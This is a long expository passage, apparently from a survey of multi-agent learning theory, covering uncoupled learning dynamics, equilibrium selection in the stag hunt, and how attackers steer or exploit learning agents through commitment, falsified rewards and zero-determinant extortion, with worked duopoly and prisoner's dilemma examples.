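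A rule that works in the new game must keep player 1 at 0.524 while the others are at ½. But player 1 cannot tell the two games apart, so the rule also keeps player 1 there in the original game, where player 1 should return to ½. The same argument applies to every nearby probability and to each player. So near the equilibrium, no player directly corrects their own deviation. The matrix that describes how each player's movement responds to small changes in each strategy therefore has a zero diagonal. Its eigenvalues sum to zero, but stable convergence requires all of them to have negative real parts. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) applies the same argument to players who use quantum states as strategies.

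The theorem still allows several kinds of convergence. Convergent uncoupled rules exist for zero-sum games, where players can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in every game. Where a pure Nash equilibrium exists, players can find one by random search, and Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that they need to remember only the last two rounds. For example, each player could repeat their action if it was a best reply and nobody changed actions in those two rounds, and otherwise choose at random. This search stops only at a pure Nash equilibrium, which may take very long to reach in a large game.

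Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, give learners extra internal variables, such as a forecast of where payoffs are heading. For almost any game with an equilibrium in which every player uses every action, they show how to construct an uncoupled rule of this kind that converges to that equilibrium from nearby. But they also construct pairs of games in which any such rule that converges to equilibrium in one game fails to do so in the other.

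Even when players know all the payoffs, some games have no deterministic rule that stays put at every Nash equilibrium and makes steady progress towards the equilibria from everywhere else. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) proves this, measuring progress by a quantity that keeps falling and is the same at all connected equilibria. Its example is a two-player game with three actions each, whose Nash equilibria form a closed loop. If every path led steadily to the loop, one could shrink the space of all strategies into a thin band around it. Topology rules this out because the band has a hole and the space of all strategies does not.

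Such games are rare, since almost any small change in the payoffs breaks the loop. But an earlier version of the work, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), gives a related result for approximate equilibria that still holds after small changes in the payoffs. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the result covers strategies from which no player can gain more than about 0.09 by switching, though it also assumes that the learning rule doesn't move away from any of these strategies.

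For games without such coincidences in their payoffs, one convergent rule is to compute a Nash equilibrium and move straight towards it, but computing the equilibrium is PPAD-hard. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, conjecture that for every rule that converges in all games, computing even a single step is intractable. They prove this for two families of rules under standard complexity assumptions, but the general conjecture is still open.

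Computing equilibria is even harder in Markov games. A stationary policy depends only on the current state, not on the time or earlier play. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that computing even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with two players. Their proof uses games in which only one player acts in each state. There are then no simultaneous actions to correlate, so the problem is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem stays hard when both players act in every state but only one of them influences the next state.

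Policies that may change over time avoid this difficulty. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes decentralised algorithms that learn coarse correlated equilibria in such policies in polynomial time.

### The stag hunt

A game may also have several equilibria that learners can reach. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can catch only together, and a hare, which either can catch alone:

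| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The game has two pure Nash equilibria, one in which both hunters choose stag and one in which both choose hare. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability q, a hunter gets 4q on average from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is better only when q is above 0.75. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag with probability 0.75.

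Suppose both hunters use the gradient rule with a step size of 0.05. If p and q are the first and second hunters' probabilities of choosing stag, the first hunter's update is p ← p + 0.05(4q − 3), and the second's is the same with p and q exchanged. Starting from 0.5 each, both probabilities reach 0 in 7 steps, and the hunters settle on hare, the worse equilibrium. Starting from 0.8 each, both reach 1 in 9 steps. With equal step sizes, the hunters end at stag if p + q starts above 1.5 and at hare if it starts below. If the starting probabilities were drawn uniformly at random, only one pair in eight would end at stag.

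Almost no starting point leads to the mixed equilibrium. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that some pure equilibria are just as unstable under gradient-based learning. These include equilibria that economists and computer scientists use to calculate how inefficient a game can be.

Step sizes also affect where learners settle. If the first hunter starts at 0.5 and the second at 0.9, equal step sizes lead them to hare, because the sum is only 1.4. If the first hunter's step size is four times the second's, they end at stag, because the first hunter responds to the second's high probability before it has fallen far. The slower learner has more influence on the outcome, and a hunter who never changes has the most. Large steps can prevent learners from settling. Bailey and Piliouras cite proofs that learning with fixed step sizes can become chaotic even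 in small coordination games.

Exploration can also decide which equilibrium learners reach. Q-learning programs often begin by choosing almost entirely at random and explore less as they learn. While both hunters act at random, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so both learn to prefer hare. As exploration declines, each sees the other hunt stag even less often. A stag equilibrium can survive only if each hunter explores less than half the time, and by then both have learned to hunt hare.

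### Risk dominance and rare mistakes

In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten named two ways in which one equilibrium can be preferable to another. Stag is payoff-dominant, because both hunters get a higher payoff there. Hare is risk-dominant, which in a symmetric game with two actions means that it is the better choice against someone equally likely to do either. Learners that start near 50% therefore tend towards the risk-dominant equilibrium, whether or not it has the higher payoff. In the stag hunt, stag would be risk-dominant as well if the payoff for a hare were less than 2.

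In 1993 Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately H. Peyton Young, asked where play ends up if players occasionally make mistakes. Their answer was the stochastically stable equilibria, where play still spends a substantial share of its time in the long run as mistakes become extremely rare. In games like the stag hunt, only the risk-dominant equilibrium is stochastically stable.

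The reason is that it takes fewer mistakes to move the population from stag to hare than from hare to stag. In a population of 20 hunters, each chooses the best reply to what the population did in the previous round. If all hunt stag, 6 simultaneous mistakes bring the share of stag hunters down to 70%, and everyone switches to hare. If all hunt hare, it takes 16 simultaneous mistakes to raise the share of stag hunters above 75%. When mistakes are rare, a switch from hare to stag is therefore far less likely than a switch from stag to hare.

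This prediction can take a very long time to come true. If each hunter makes a mistake 1% of the time, the population leaves stag about once in 30 million rounds and leaves hare about once in 10²⁸ rounds. Over any realistic period, the outcome depends on where play first settled. Rare mistakes also do not favor one equilibrium over another when the two are mirror images. *α-Rank*, which ranks strategies by how often an evolving population uses them, illustrates this with the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. The populations spend equal time at each player's preferred outcome.

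### Learning rules that favour the better equilibrium

Some reinforcement learning methods are designed to make agents optimistic. Hysteretic Q-learning, which Laëtitia Matignon, Guillaume Laurent and Nadine Le Fort-Piat published in 2007, uses a step size α when a reward is better than expected and a smaller one, β, when it is worse. With a partner who hunts stag half the time, the estimate for stag settles around 4α/(α + β) instead of 2. This is above 3, the payoff for hare, if β is less than a third of α, so two such learners can move from random play to stag.

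Pareto Actor-Critic, which Filippos Christianos, Georgios Papoudakis and Stefano Albrecht published in 2023, is meant for games in which all agents prefer the same outcome. During training, each agent assumes that the others will choose the actions that are best for it. In the stag hunt, it values stag at 4 and hare at 3 from the start, so it moves towards stag whatever the starting point. In the authors' tests, it earned higher rewards than seven other algorithms. If the assumption is wrong and the partner hunts hare, an agent that keeps hunting stag earns 0 a round instead of 3.

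Another approach lets one player move first. In the stag hunt, the leader chooses stag, the follower sees this and does the same, and both earn 4. Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games*, study a version of Q-learning for Markov games with this order of moves. They contrast it with Nash Q-learning, which replaces the maximum in the usual update with the value of a Nash equilibrium. Nash Q-learning has no general convergence guarantee, partly because a state may have several equilibria and the update may not shrink errors.

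For rewards between −1 and 1, Jeong and Lee prove that after k updates the error in the leader's estimates is at most

6γᵏ / (1 − γ) + 3ε / (1 − γ),

where ε must be at least as large as the leader's loss if the follower does something other than the best response. The first term vanishes, but the second does not. If one divides the stag hunt's payoffs by 4 to fit the range, ε is at least 1, and the second term is larger than any error the estimates could possibly have. The bound is therefore informative only when the follower's choice makes little difference to the leader.

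### Early influence with lasting effects

When several equilibria are stable, a player can change the long-run outcome with a brief intervention. Suppose the second hunter uses the gradient rule with a step size of 0.05 and starts at 0.5, while the first hunter hunts stag every round. The second hunter's probability of choosing stag rises by 0.05 a round and passes 0.75 after six rounds. Over those six rounds, the first hunter earns 3 less in total than by hunting hare. The first hunter recovers this loss over the next five rounds and then earns 4 a round instead of 3. An outsider who paid both hunters to choose stag for a few rounds could produce the same outcome.

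Here the second hunter also gains. An attacker can use the same method when the equilibria divide the profits differently, as in the two-firm market with whole-number outputs. Suppose firm 1 produces 6 from the start. Firm 2's best output is then 3, which earns 9, while 2 and 4 each earn 8. Once firm 2 has settled on 3, firm 1 lowers its output to 5. The firms are then at the lopsided equilibrium (5, 3), where firm 1 earns 20 a round and firm 2 earns 12.

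But this outcome is fragile because firm 2 also earns 12 if it produces 4. If firm 2 averages all its past rewards, it will tend to stay at 3, since its estimate for 4 still includes the low rewards from the early rounds. With a constant step size, those rewards gradually lose weight in the estimate and firm 2 may switch to 4, in which case firm 1's best reply is also 4. In Chicken, by contrast, a driver who deviates unilaterally from either pure equilibrium is strictly worse off, so the effect of an early push does not depend on how the victim breaks a tie.

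## When a stable outcome is exploitative

In the whole-number version of the two-firm market, an early push by firm 1 left the firms at outputs of 5 and 3, where firm 1 earns 20 a round and firm 2 earns 12. Whether this is exploitation depends on the baseline, and researchers have not agreed on one.

*StratFormer* (2026), which trains agents for poker-like games, defines a strategy's exploitability as the extra payoff, relative to equilibrium, that an opponent can get by countering it optimally. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads 80% of the time has an exploitability of 0.6. Hartline instead compares payoffs with the Stackelberg value, and calls a learning rule manipulable if some leader in some game can sustain a higher payoff than that value against it. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) defines extortion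 as securing a disproportionate share of whatever the players earn above what they would get if neither cooperated. These definitions apply to a strategy, a learning rule and an attacker's way of playing, respectively, so judging the outcome where learning settles requires combining parts of them.

### A working definition

An outcome is exploitative, relative to a stated benchmark equilibrium, if it meets three conditions:

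- **Stability:** the victim's learning rule does not leave the outcome while the attacker keeps its strategy.
- **Gain:** the attacker earns more than at the benchmark.
- **Loss:** the victim earns less than at the benchmark.

Stability refers to the players' strategies, so their actions may still vary from round to round. Gain and loss are long-run averages and exclude whatever the attacker gave up to reach the stable outcome.

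Whether an outcome counts as exploitative can depend on the choice of benchmark. Suppose the attacker in Chicken always stays on course and the victim has learned to swerve, so the attacker gets 7 and the victim gets 2.

| Benchmark | Payoffs there (attacker, victim) | Attacker's gain | Victim's loss | Exploitative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed Nash equilibrium | 4.67, 4.67 | 2.33 | 2.67 | Yes |
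| Correlated equilibrium | 5, 5 | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| The other pure Nash equilibrium | 2, 7 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, attacker leading | 7, 2 | 0 | 0 | No |

The Stackelberg value is a suitable benchmark for comparing learning rules, because a patient leader can get it against any no-regret learner. The victim's owner has more reason to use the Nash equilibrium profit, which is what the program would have earned if nobody had steered it. The two-firm market with unrestricted outputs has only one Nash equilibrium, in which each firm earns a profit of 16, so the owner doesn't have to choose between equilibria.

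### Four kinds of exploitative outcome

Sometimes the attacker only has to influence which of several Nash equilibria the players reach, as in Chicken or in the whole-number market with outputs (5, 3). Such an outcome can last even if the attacker goes back to ordinary learning.

A commitment outcome depends on the attacker forgoing its own best response. When firm 1 holds its output at 6, firm 2's best response is to produce 3. Firm 1 would then earn more for a while by producing 4.5, its best response to 3. If firm 1 stopped holding its output at 6 and both firms followed their gradients, their outputs would drift back to 4 each.

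A victim can also settle on an output that is not a best response. Suppose firm 2 chooses among whole numbers, tries each a few times at the start, and then always picks the one with the highest estimated profit. Firm 1 produces 8 during the trial period. Outputs of 1, 2 and 3 then earn firm 2 profits of 3, 4 and 3, and larger outputs earn nothing, so it settles on 2. Firm 1 now cuts its output to 5. Firm 2's profit rises to 10, which raises its estimate for 2, so it never tries 3 or 4 again and never learns that either would now earn 12. Firm 1 earns 25, more than it could earn by committing to any output against a rival that best-responds.

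Finally, the players may reach an equilibrium of a falsified game. Suppose firm 1 tampers with the profit reports that firm 2's program learns from, subtracting 3 for every unit firm 2 sells. The program acts as if each unit cost 3 to make, and its best response becomes (9 − x₁) / 2. If both firms learn by the gradient rule, they converge to outputs of 5 and 2. Firm 2's reports show a profit of 4, but the firm actually earns 10 and could earn 12.25 by producing 3.5.

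| Kind | Outputs | Profits | Is firm 1 best-responding? | Is firm 2 best-responding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing Nash equilibrium | 5, 3 | 20, 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Commitment outcome | 6, 3 | 18, 9 | No | Yes |
| Rest point that is no equilibrium | 5, 2 | 25, 10 | Yes | No |
| Equilibrium of a falsified game | 5, 2 | 25, 10 | Yes | Only to the false profits |

The last two rows have the same outputs and profits but need different remedies. A firm that stopped experimenting too early can escape by experimenting again. More experimenting doesn't help a firm whose reports are falsified, because the reports are wrong about every output it tries.

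### Exploitation that never settles

Some attacks work only while the attacker keeps changing its actions. In matching pennies, an opponent who predicts the next move of a learner with a constant step size wins nearly every round, but the learner's estimates never stop changing, so play never reaches a stable outcome. Hartline's definition of manipulability still covers such cases because it compares payoffs over the whole run.

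Against a no-regret learner, an attacker that only plays the game must keep changing its strategy to earn more than the Stackelberg value. If both players' strategies in a repeated matrix game stopped changing, with each player choosing its actions independently of earlier rounds, the learner would have to be best-responding, because any other strategy would leave it with regret. The attacker could then earn at most the Stackelberg value. In the trial-period example, firm 1 earned more than that only because firm 2 had stopped exploring, which left firm 2 with a regret of 2 per round.

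### What an attacker can do

Attackers differ in how they can influence the learner. The weakest can only play the game like any other player, and must accept any losses from its own moves. It can still give the learner misleading experience. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) studies followers that use an upper confidence bound rule, which picks the action with the highest average reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The leader first plays so that one action gives the follower high rewards, then benefits later when the follower keeps choosing it. In games that meet certain conditions, the leader ends up with more than the Stackelberg value.

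The attacker needs some knowledge of the payoffs or the learning rule. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) examines whether someone without full knowledge of the game can still steer a no-regret learner to the Stackelberg outcome.

Other attackers also have leaked information, such as advance notice of the learner's next experiment. The attacker can time its changes to match the experiment, making the learner misjudge the effect of its own actions and settle at a deceptive Nash equilibrium.

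An attacker that alters what the learner observes has much more power. If firm 1 subtracted 12 a unit from the reports instead of 3, firm 2 would stop producing, and firm 1 would earn 36 as a monopolist. An outsider who corrupts the data can also steer both firms for its own purposes, but its gain then has to be measured outside the game.

An attacker can also change the learner's rewards by paying it money, which the learner keeps. Suppose firm 1 produces 5 and pays firm 2 a fee of 7 in every round in which firm 2 produces 2. Firm 2 then earns 17 and firm 1 earns 18, both more than at the Nash equilibrium, so firm 1 is not exploiting firm 2. The buyers lose, because the price rises from 4 to 5. A temporary payment is more dangerous to the learner, because the attacker may stop paying once the learner has settled at an equilibrium where it earns less.

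### Extortion in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson found a commitment that needs no leak, payment or tampering, and no memory beyond the previous round. Their game is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. If the game is played once, both players defect and get a payoff of 1 each. In a repeated game, each player can base its next move on the other's last move.

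The attacker's strategy is a set of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible result of the previous round. The last column gives Press and Dyson's values for an extortion factor of 3, and the two columns before it show how to derive them.

| Previous round (attacker, learner) | Rewards | (attacker's reward − 1) − 3 × (learner's reward − 1) | The same, divided by 26 | Probability of cooperating |
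|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | −4 | −2/13 | 11/13 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 | −13 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5, 0 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column equals the one before it, plus 1 in the rows where the attacker has just cooperated. The fourth column is therefore the expected change in the attacker's cooperation from one round to the next, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes must average out to zero, because cooperation can never rise above 1 or fall below 0. The third column is 26 times the fourth, so it also averages zero. Writing s_A and s_L for the attacker's and the learner's average scores, this means

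s_A − 1 = 3(s_L − 1).

The attacker's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is three times the learner's. This relation holds for any strategy the learner uses, so the learner cannot break it with a longer memory or a quick change of tactics. Press and Dyson derived it by writing the scores as determinants, one of which the attacker can set to zero, so they called such strategies zero-determinant.

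The learner can still choose where on this line to end up. Consider a simple learner that cooperates with probability q in every round. The attacker then cooperates in a share 7q / (13 − 2q) of the rounds, which gives the learner an average score of

s_L = 1 + 5q(3 − q) / (13 − 2q).

This rises all the way from q = 0 to q = 1, so a learner that makes small changes to q and keeps those that raise its score moves to full cooperation. The attacker then cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds. The learner gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, for an average of 21/11 ≈ 1.91, while the attacker averages 41/11 ≈ 3.73. Press and Dyson report the same scores. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012) also notes that constant cooperation is the best reply to an extortioner.

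For learners that adjust all four of their probabilities, Press and Dyson relied on simulations rather than a proof. With an extortion factor of 5, every learner they tried reached the maximum payoff of 1.59, which gave the attacker 3.94.

Here too, whether the outcome is exploitative depends on the benchmark. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the repeated game, for example when both players copy each other's last move, and it earns each player 3. Compared with that, the attacker gains 0.73 and the learner loses 1.09. Compared with mutual defection, the learner gains 0.91, so by that benchmark the outcome is not exploitative.

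The attack also requires a learner that improves its long-run score. External regret does not account for how the attacker would react, so a no-regret learner ends up defecting in nearly every round, and both players get a payoff of about 1.

An attacker can use a related strategy to fix the learner's score. If it cooperates with probabilities 0.99, 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 after the four results in the table, the learner scores 2 whatever the learner does. Press and Dyson suggest that an attacker could slowly vary this score to reward whatever behaviour it chooses, and so guide how the learner develops. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how agents trained with M-FOS, a method for influencing opponents' learning, discovered zero-determinant extortion on their own.

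### Payoff control in other games

*Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) extends the theory to games with more actions, including Chicken. Extortion is harder in markets. In *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game*, Ueda, Yagi and Ichinose (2025) study firms that choose outputs and pay a cost for each unit. They prove that no strategy that switches between two outputs can enforce an extortion factor above 1. For instance, if the baseline is zero profit, a victim that floods the market makes a large loss. The extortioner would then have to lose even more, but no output available to it produces such a loss.

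The factor can be exactly 1, which forces the two firms' average profits to be equal. In a simulation where the price was 2 minus total output and each unit cost 1, Ueda and colleagues set a firm with this strategy against a learner that could produce either 1/3, the Nash output, or 1/4, its share of a cartel's output. The learner settled on 1/4, which Ueda and colleagues describe as collusion. But both firms then averaged a profit of about 0.054, roughly half the 0.111 they would have earned at the Nash equilibrium. The controlling firm mostly produced 1/2 and equalised profits by occasionally flooding the market at great cost to itself. The strategy failed to steer two learners, which both mostly produced the Nash output.

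### Do extortioners prosper?

One objection to Press and Dyson is that extortioners do badly against each other. An extortioner never cooperates after both players have defected, so two of them end up defecting forever and get 1 each. This matters in a population where successful strategies spread. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) shows why, using the strategy that fixes its opponent's score at 2. Its opponent was Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. The controlling strategy won every direct contest, by about 2.45 to 2. But Pavlov players earn 3 from one another, while controllers hold one another to 2, so Pavlov took over the population whatever the starting shares. Controllers could survive if they recognised and cooperated with each other, at least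 until other strategies evolved to fool them.

In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) found that evolution favours generous zero-determinant strategies over extortionate ones. When a player uses a generous strategy, either both players earn the full payoff for cooperation or the generous player earns less than the other. In simulated populations of 100 that began with extortioners, generous strategies took over. Extortion did well only in very small populations.

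These results show which strategies spread, but they don't address the case of one attacker and one learner. A firm with a single rival won't play against a copy of its own strategy unless the rival buys the same software.

Another objection is that victims may refuse to give in. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. The payoffs were the usual ones in units of 10 euro cents. Each program used one of four strategies:

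| Program's strategy | Students | Program's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (factor 3) | 16 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion (factor 1.5) | 14 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | 14 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | 16 | €0.237 |

The extortioners earned more than their human opponents, as they must in theory, but less than the generous programs. If the students had cooperated fully, the strong extortioner would have earned about €0.37 a round. But students cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against extortioners, compared with 67.7% against generous programs. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortioners never cooperated. Against the strong extortioner, a student who cooperated 10% less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

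*Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) raises the possibility that sixty rounds were too few for participants to learn that cooperating was in their interest. The published version, *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), states the conclusion more cautiously. Hilbe and colleagues had considered the same explanation and doubted it, because students did learn to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. More than half of the participants also said that a wish for equality had influenced their decisions.

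Later experiments suggest that people can extort others successfully when the victim's position is weak. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, where co-players could be replaced, extortioners earned 27.1 cents and their partners 16.1, while both sides earned 22.1 in groups without an extortioner. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people extorted successfully only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other games, attempts at extortion destroyed cooperation. Outside incentives can keep people extorting even when victims resist. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players, but did not back down when a €10 bonus rewarded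 outdoing the partner.

A program that maximises only its own score won't refuse an exploitative outcome out of fairness, but it might refuse as a bargaining tactic if it could predict the attacker's response. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. With an extortion factor of 3, full refusal lowers the learner's score by 0.91 a round and the attacker's by 2.73, so an attacker that monitors the game may lower its demand. If the attacker has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to the learner, refusal lowers the learner's score without winning it better terms.

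### Price leadership

Commitment need not hurt the player who responds to it. Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical goods and set prices instead of outputs. Firm 1 sells 12 − 3p₁ + 2p₂ units, firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices exchanged, and production is free. At the only Nash equilibrium both charge 3 and earn 27. If firm 1 commits to the price that is best for it, given firm 2's reply, the result is:

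| | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 3 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| Firm 1 leads | 3.43 | 3.14 | 27.43 | 29.63 |

A learner in firm 2's position would settle at 3.14, so the outcome is stable. Firm 1 gains, but firm 2 gains even more because it can undercut a rival that has raised its price. Firm 1 has therefore steered firm 2 without exploiting it, and buyers pay more for both goods.

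Output leadership has the opposite effects. When firm 1 commits to an output of 6 in the original market, firm 2 is worse off, but total output rises from 8 to 9 and the price falls from 4 to 3. The lecture notes *Intermediate Microeconomics* show that in markets of this type generally, the price is lowest and buyers benefit most when one firm leads.

von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, proved that there is nothing in between. In symmetric two-firm games that meet some standard conditions, the follower earns either more than the leader or less than it would at the Nash equilibrium. A leader that gains from its commitment and ends up ahead of its follower is therefore always exploiting it, by the Nash benchmark. The buyers' losses need a separate measurement, since in these two markets they lose when the follower gains and gain when it loses.

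## Exploiting a no-regret learner through one's own play

When firm 1 holds its output at 6, a rival that follows its profit gradient settles at 3. So does any other no-regret learner, so an attacker can profit from commitment without knowing how its victim learns. An attacker that knows the learning rule can sometimes earn more by changing its play over time.

### Commitment works against any no-regret learner

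If firm 1 commits to an output x₁ and firm 2 replies with (12 − x₁)/2, firm 1 earns x₁(12 − x₁)/2. This profit peaks at 18 when x₁ is 6. Randomising around 6 would lower the profit, so 18 is the Stackelberg value.

When firm 1 produces 6, firm 2 earns 9 − (x₂ − 3)². Suppose firm 2 can choose only whole numbers and its total external regret after 10,000 rounds is 200. Each round in which it produces anything but 3 adds at least 1 to its regret, so there are at most 200 such rounds. Firm 1's average profit is then at least 17.88, and firm 2's is almost 9.

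Ties make this harder. In the whole-number market, firm 1 can earn more than 18 by producing 7. Firm 2 then earns 6 from an output of either 2 or 3, but firm 1 earns 21 if firm 2 produces 2 and 14 if it produces 3. The Stackelberg value is therefore 21, but a learner has no reason to break the tie in firm 1's favour. Firm 1 can break the tie itself by producing 8 in a random tenth of the rounds. Firm 2 then averages 5.8 from producing 2 and 5.7 from producing 3. Firm 1 averages 20.5 as long as firm 2 produces 2. If firm 2's total regret over 10,000 rounds is 100, it can produce 3 in at most 1,000 of them, and firm 1 still averages about 19.8. If firm 1 produced 8 less often, it would give up less profit, but firm 2 would also lose less from each mistake and could make more of them for the same regret.

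Deng and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. Let α be the leader's best commitment and b the learner's reply that gives the leader the Stackelberg value V. Suppose no mixture of the learner's other actions is always at least as good for the learner as b. Then against some strategy α′, b beats every other action by at least κ > 0. The attacker plays α with probability 1 − δ and α′ with probability δ. Any other action now earns the learner at least δκ less per round than b, so a no-regret learner plays b in all but a vanishing share of rounds. By choosing a small enough δ, the attacker can bring its average payoff as close to V as it likes.

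The condition on b is necessary. If two actions always give the learner the same payoff but give the attacker different payoffs, the learner can play the one that is worse for the attacker forever and have no regret.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) extends the commitment result to players with limited budgets. The learner must have low regret and overspend little on every stretch of rounds. An attacker that also has a budget may need to play in two phases instead of using one fixed strategy.

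With several learners, the theorem fails. D'Andrea (2022), in *Playing Against No-Regret Players*, gives an example in which two learners try to coordinate and the attacker has only one action. The attacker earns 1 if they coordinate in one way and 0 if they do so in the other. Its Stackelberg value is 1, but the learners may settle on the second way and have no regret. In another example, the learners cycle through three joint actions and the attacker averages −1/3, although every Nash equilibrium between the learners would give it 0. D'Andrea proves a weaker guarantee for learners with no swap regret. Against them, the attacker can secure the value of its best commitment, calculated as if the learners will respond with the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it.

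### Beating the Stackelberg value in a three-action game

Deng and colleagues also show that an attacker can beat the Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. Their game has two actions for the attacker and three for the victim. The attacker's payoff comes first, and the small payoff in the top left corner is set to 0.1 here:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
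| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The attacker does best when it plays Bottom and the victim plays Right. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the victim's best reply is Mid, and the attacker loses 2 a round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, it averages at most 0 whether the victim plays Left or Right. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the attacker plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The victim always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The table follows the totals that each of its actions would have earned:

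| Rounds | Attacker | Victim | Left's total at the end | Mid's total at the end | Right's total at the end | Attacker earns | Victim earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 | 0 |

The attacker earns about 900, or 0.9 a round. The victim earns 0 in total, and since no fixed action would have earned more than 0, its external regret is about zero. Its swap regret is about 450, because Mid would have earned 1 in each of the 450 rounds in which the victim played Right. The victim does not switch to Mid because Mid's total still includes the 500 points that playing it would have lost in the first phase.

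The payoff of 0.1 draws the victim to Left in the first phase. If it were 0, Left and Right would be tied, and the attacker would lose 2 whenever the victim chose Right. A smaller payoff leaves the attacker more rounds to profit from later, but the victim takes longer to notice that Left is better.

Real learners are less predictable than this one. Deng and colleagues call a learning rule γ-mean-based over T rounds if it plays an action with probability at most γ whenever that action's total payoff is more than γT behind another's. They set the small payoff to √γ, so 0.1 corresponds to γ = 0.01. For that value, their proof guarantees the attacker about 470 points in 1,000 rounds against any such learner. The attacker would typically earn more against multiplicative weights, about 730 points if each point of total payoff multiplies an action's weight by about 1.105.

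A victim that sees only its own payoffs is harder to predict in short games, because it must keep trying actions that look bad. Durmann and Kleber (2026) prove in *Mean-based algorithms* that for such a learner γ cannot shrink faster than 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds.

### Why the gain does not last

The attacker's gain in the three-action game comes from changes in play, so it is not a stable outcome. At round 1,000, Mid's total equals Right's. If the attacker keeps playing Bottom, the victim switches to Mid and the attacker loses 2 a round. Returning to Top would be no better, because Left's total would take 4,500 rounds to get back to 0. The victim would play Right throughout, and the attacker would lose 9,000.

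The attacker therefore has to know roughly how long the game will last. In a game of 10,000 rounds, for example, it should play Top for the first 5,000. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, cite earlier work on contracts, where uncertainty about the game's length reduced the advantage of such schemes over a fixed contract.

Durmann and Kleber argue that mean-based learners are more "predictable" than exploitable, since the victim in this game has little external regret. They also point to studies in which both players gained. The victim here earns 0, the same as at the Stackelberg equilibrium. But it would have earned 0.1 a round at the Nash equilibrium of Top and Left, and 1 a round at the equilibrium of Bottom and Mid.

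In the two-firm market, the same kind of attack clearly hurts the victim. Suppose the firms can again choose any output, and firm 2 always produces the amount that would have earned it the most against firm 1's past outputs. That amount is (12 − q)/2, where q is firm 1's average output so far. Hartline shows that this rule, called follow the leader, can have large regret in other games, but here firm 2's output changes smoothly and its regret stays low.

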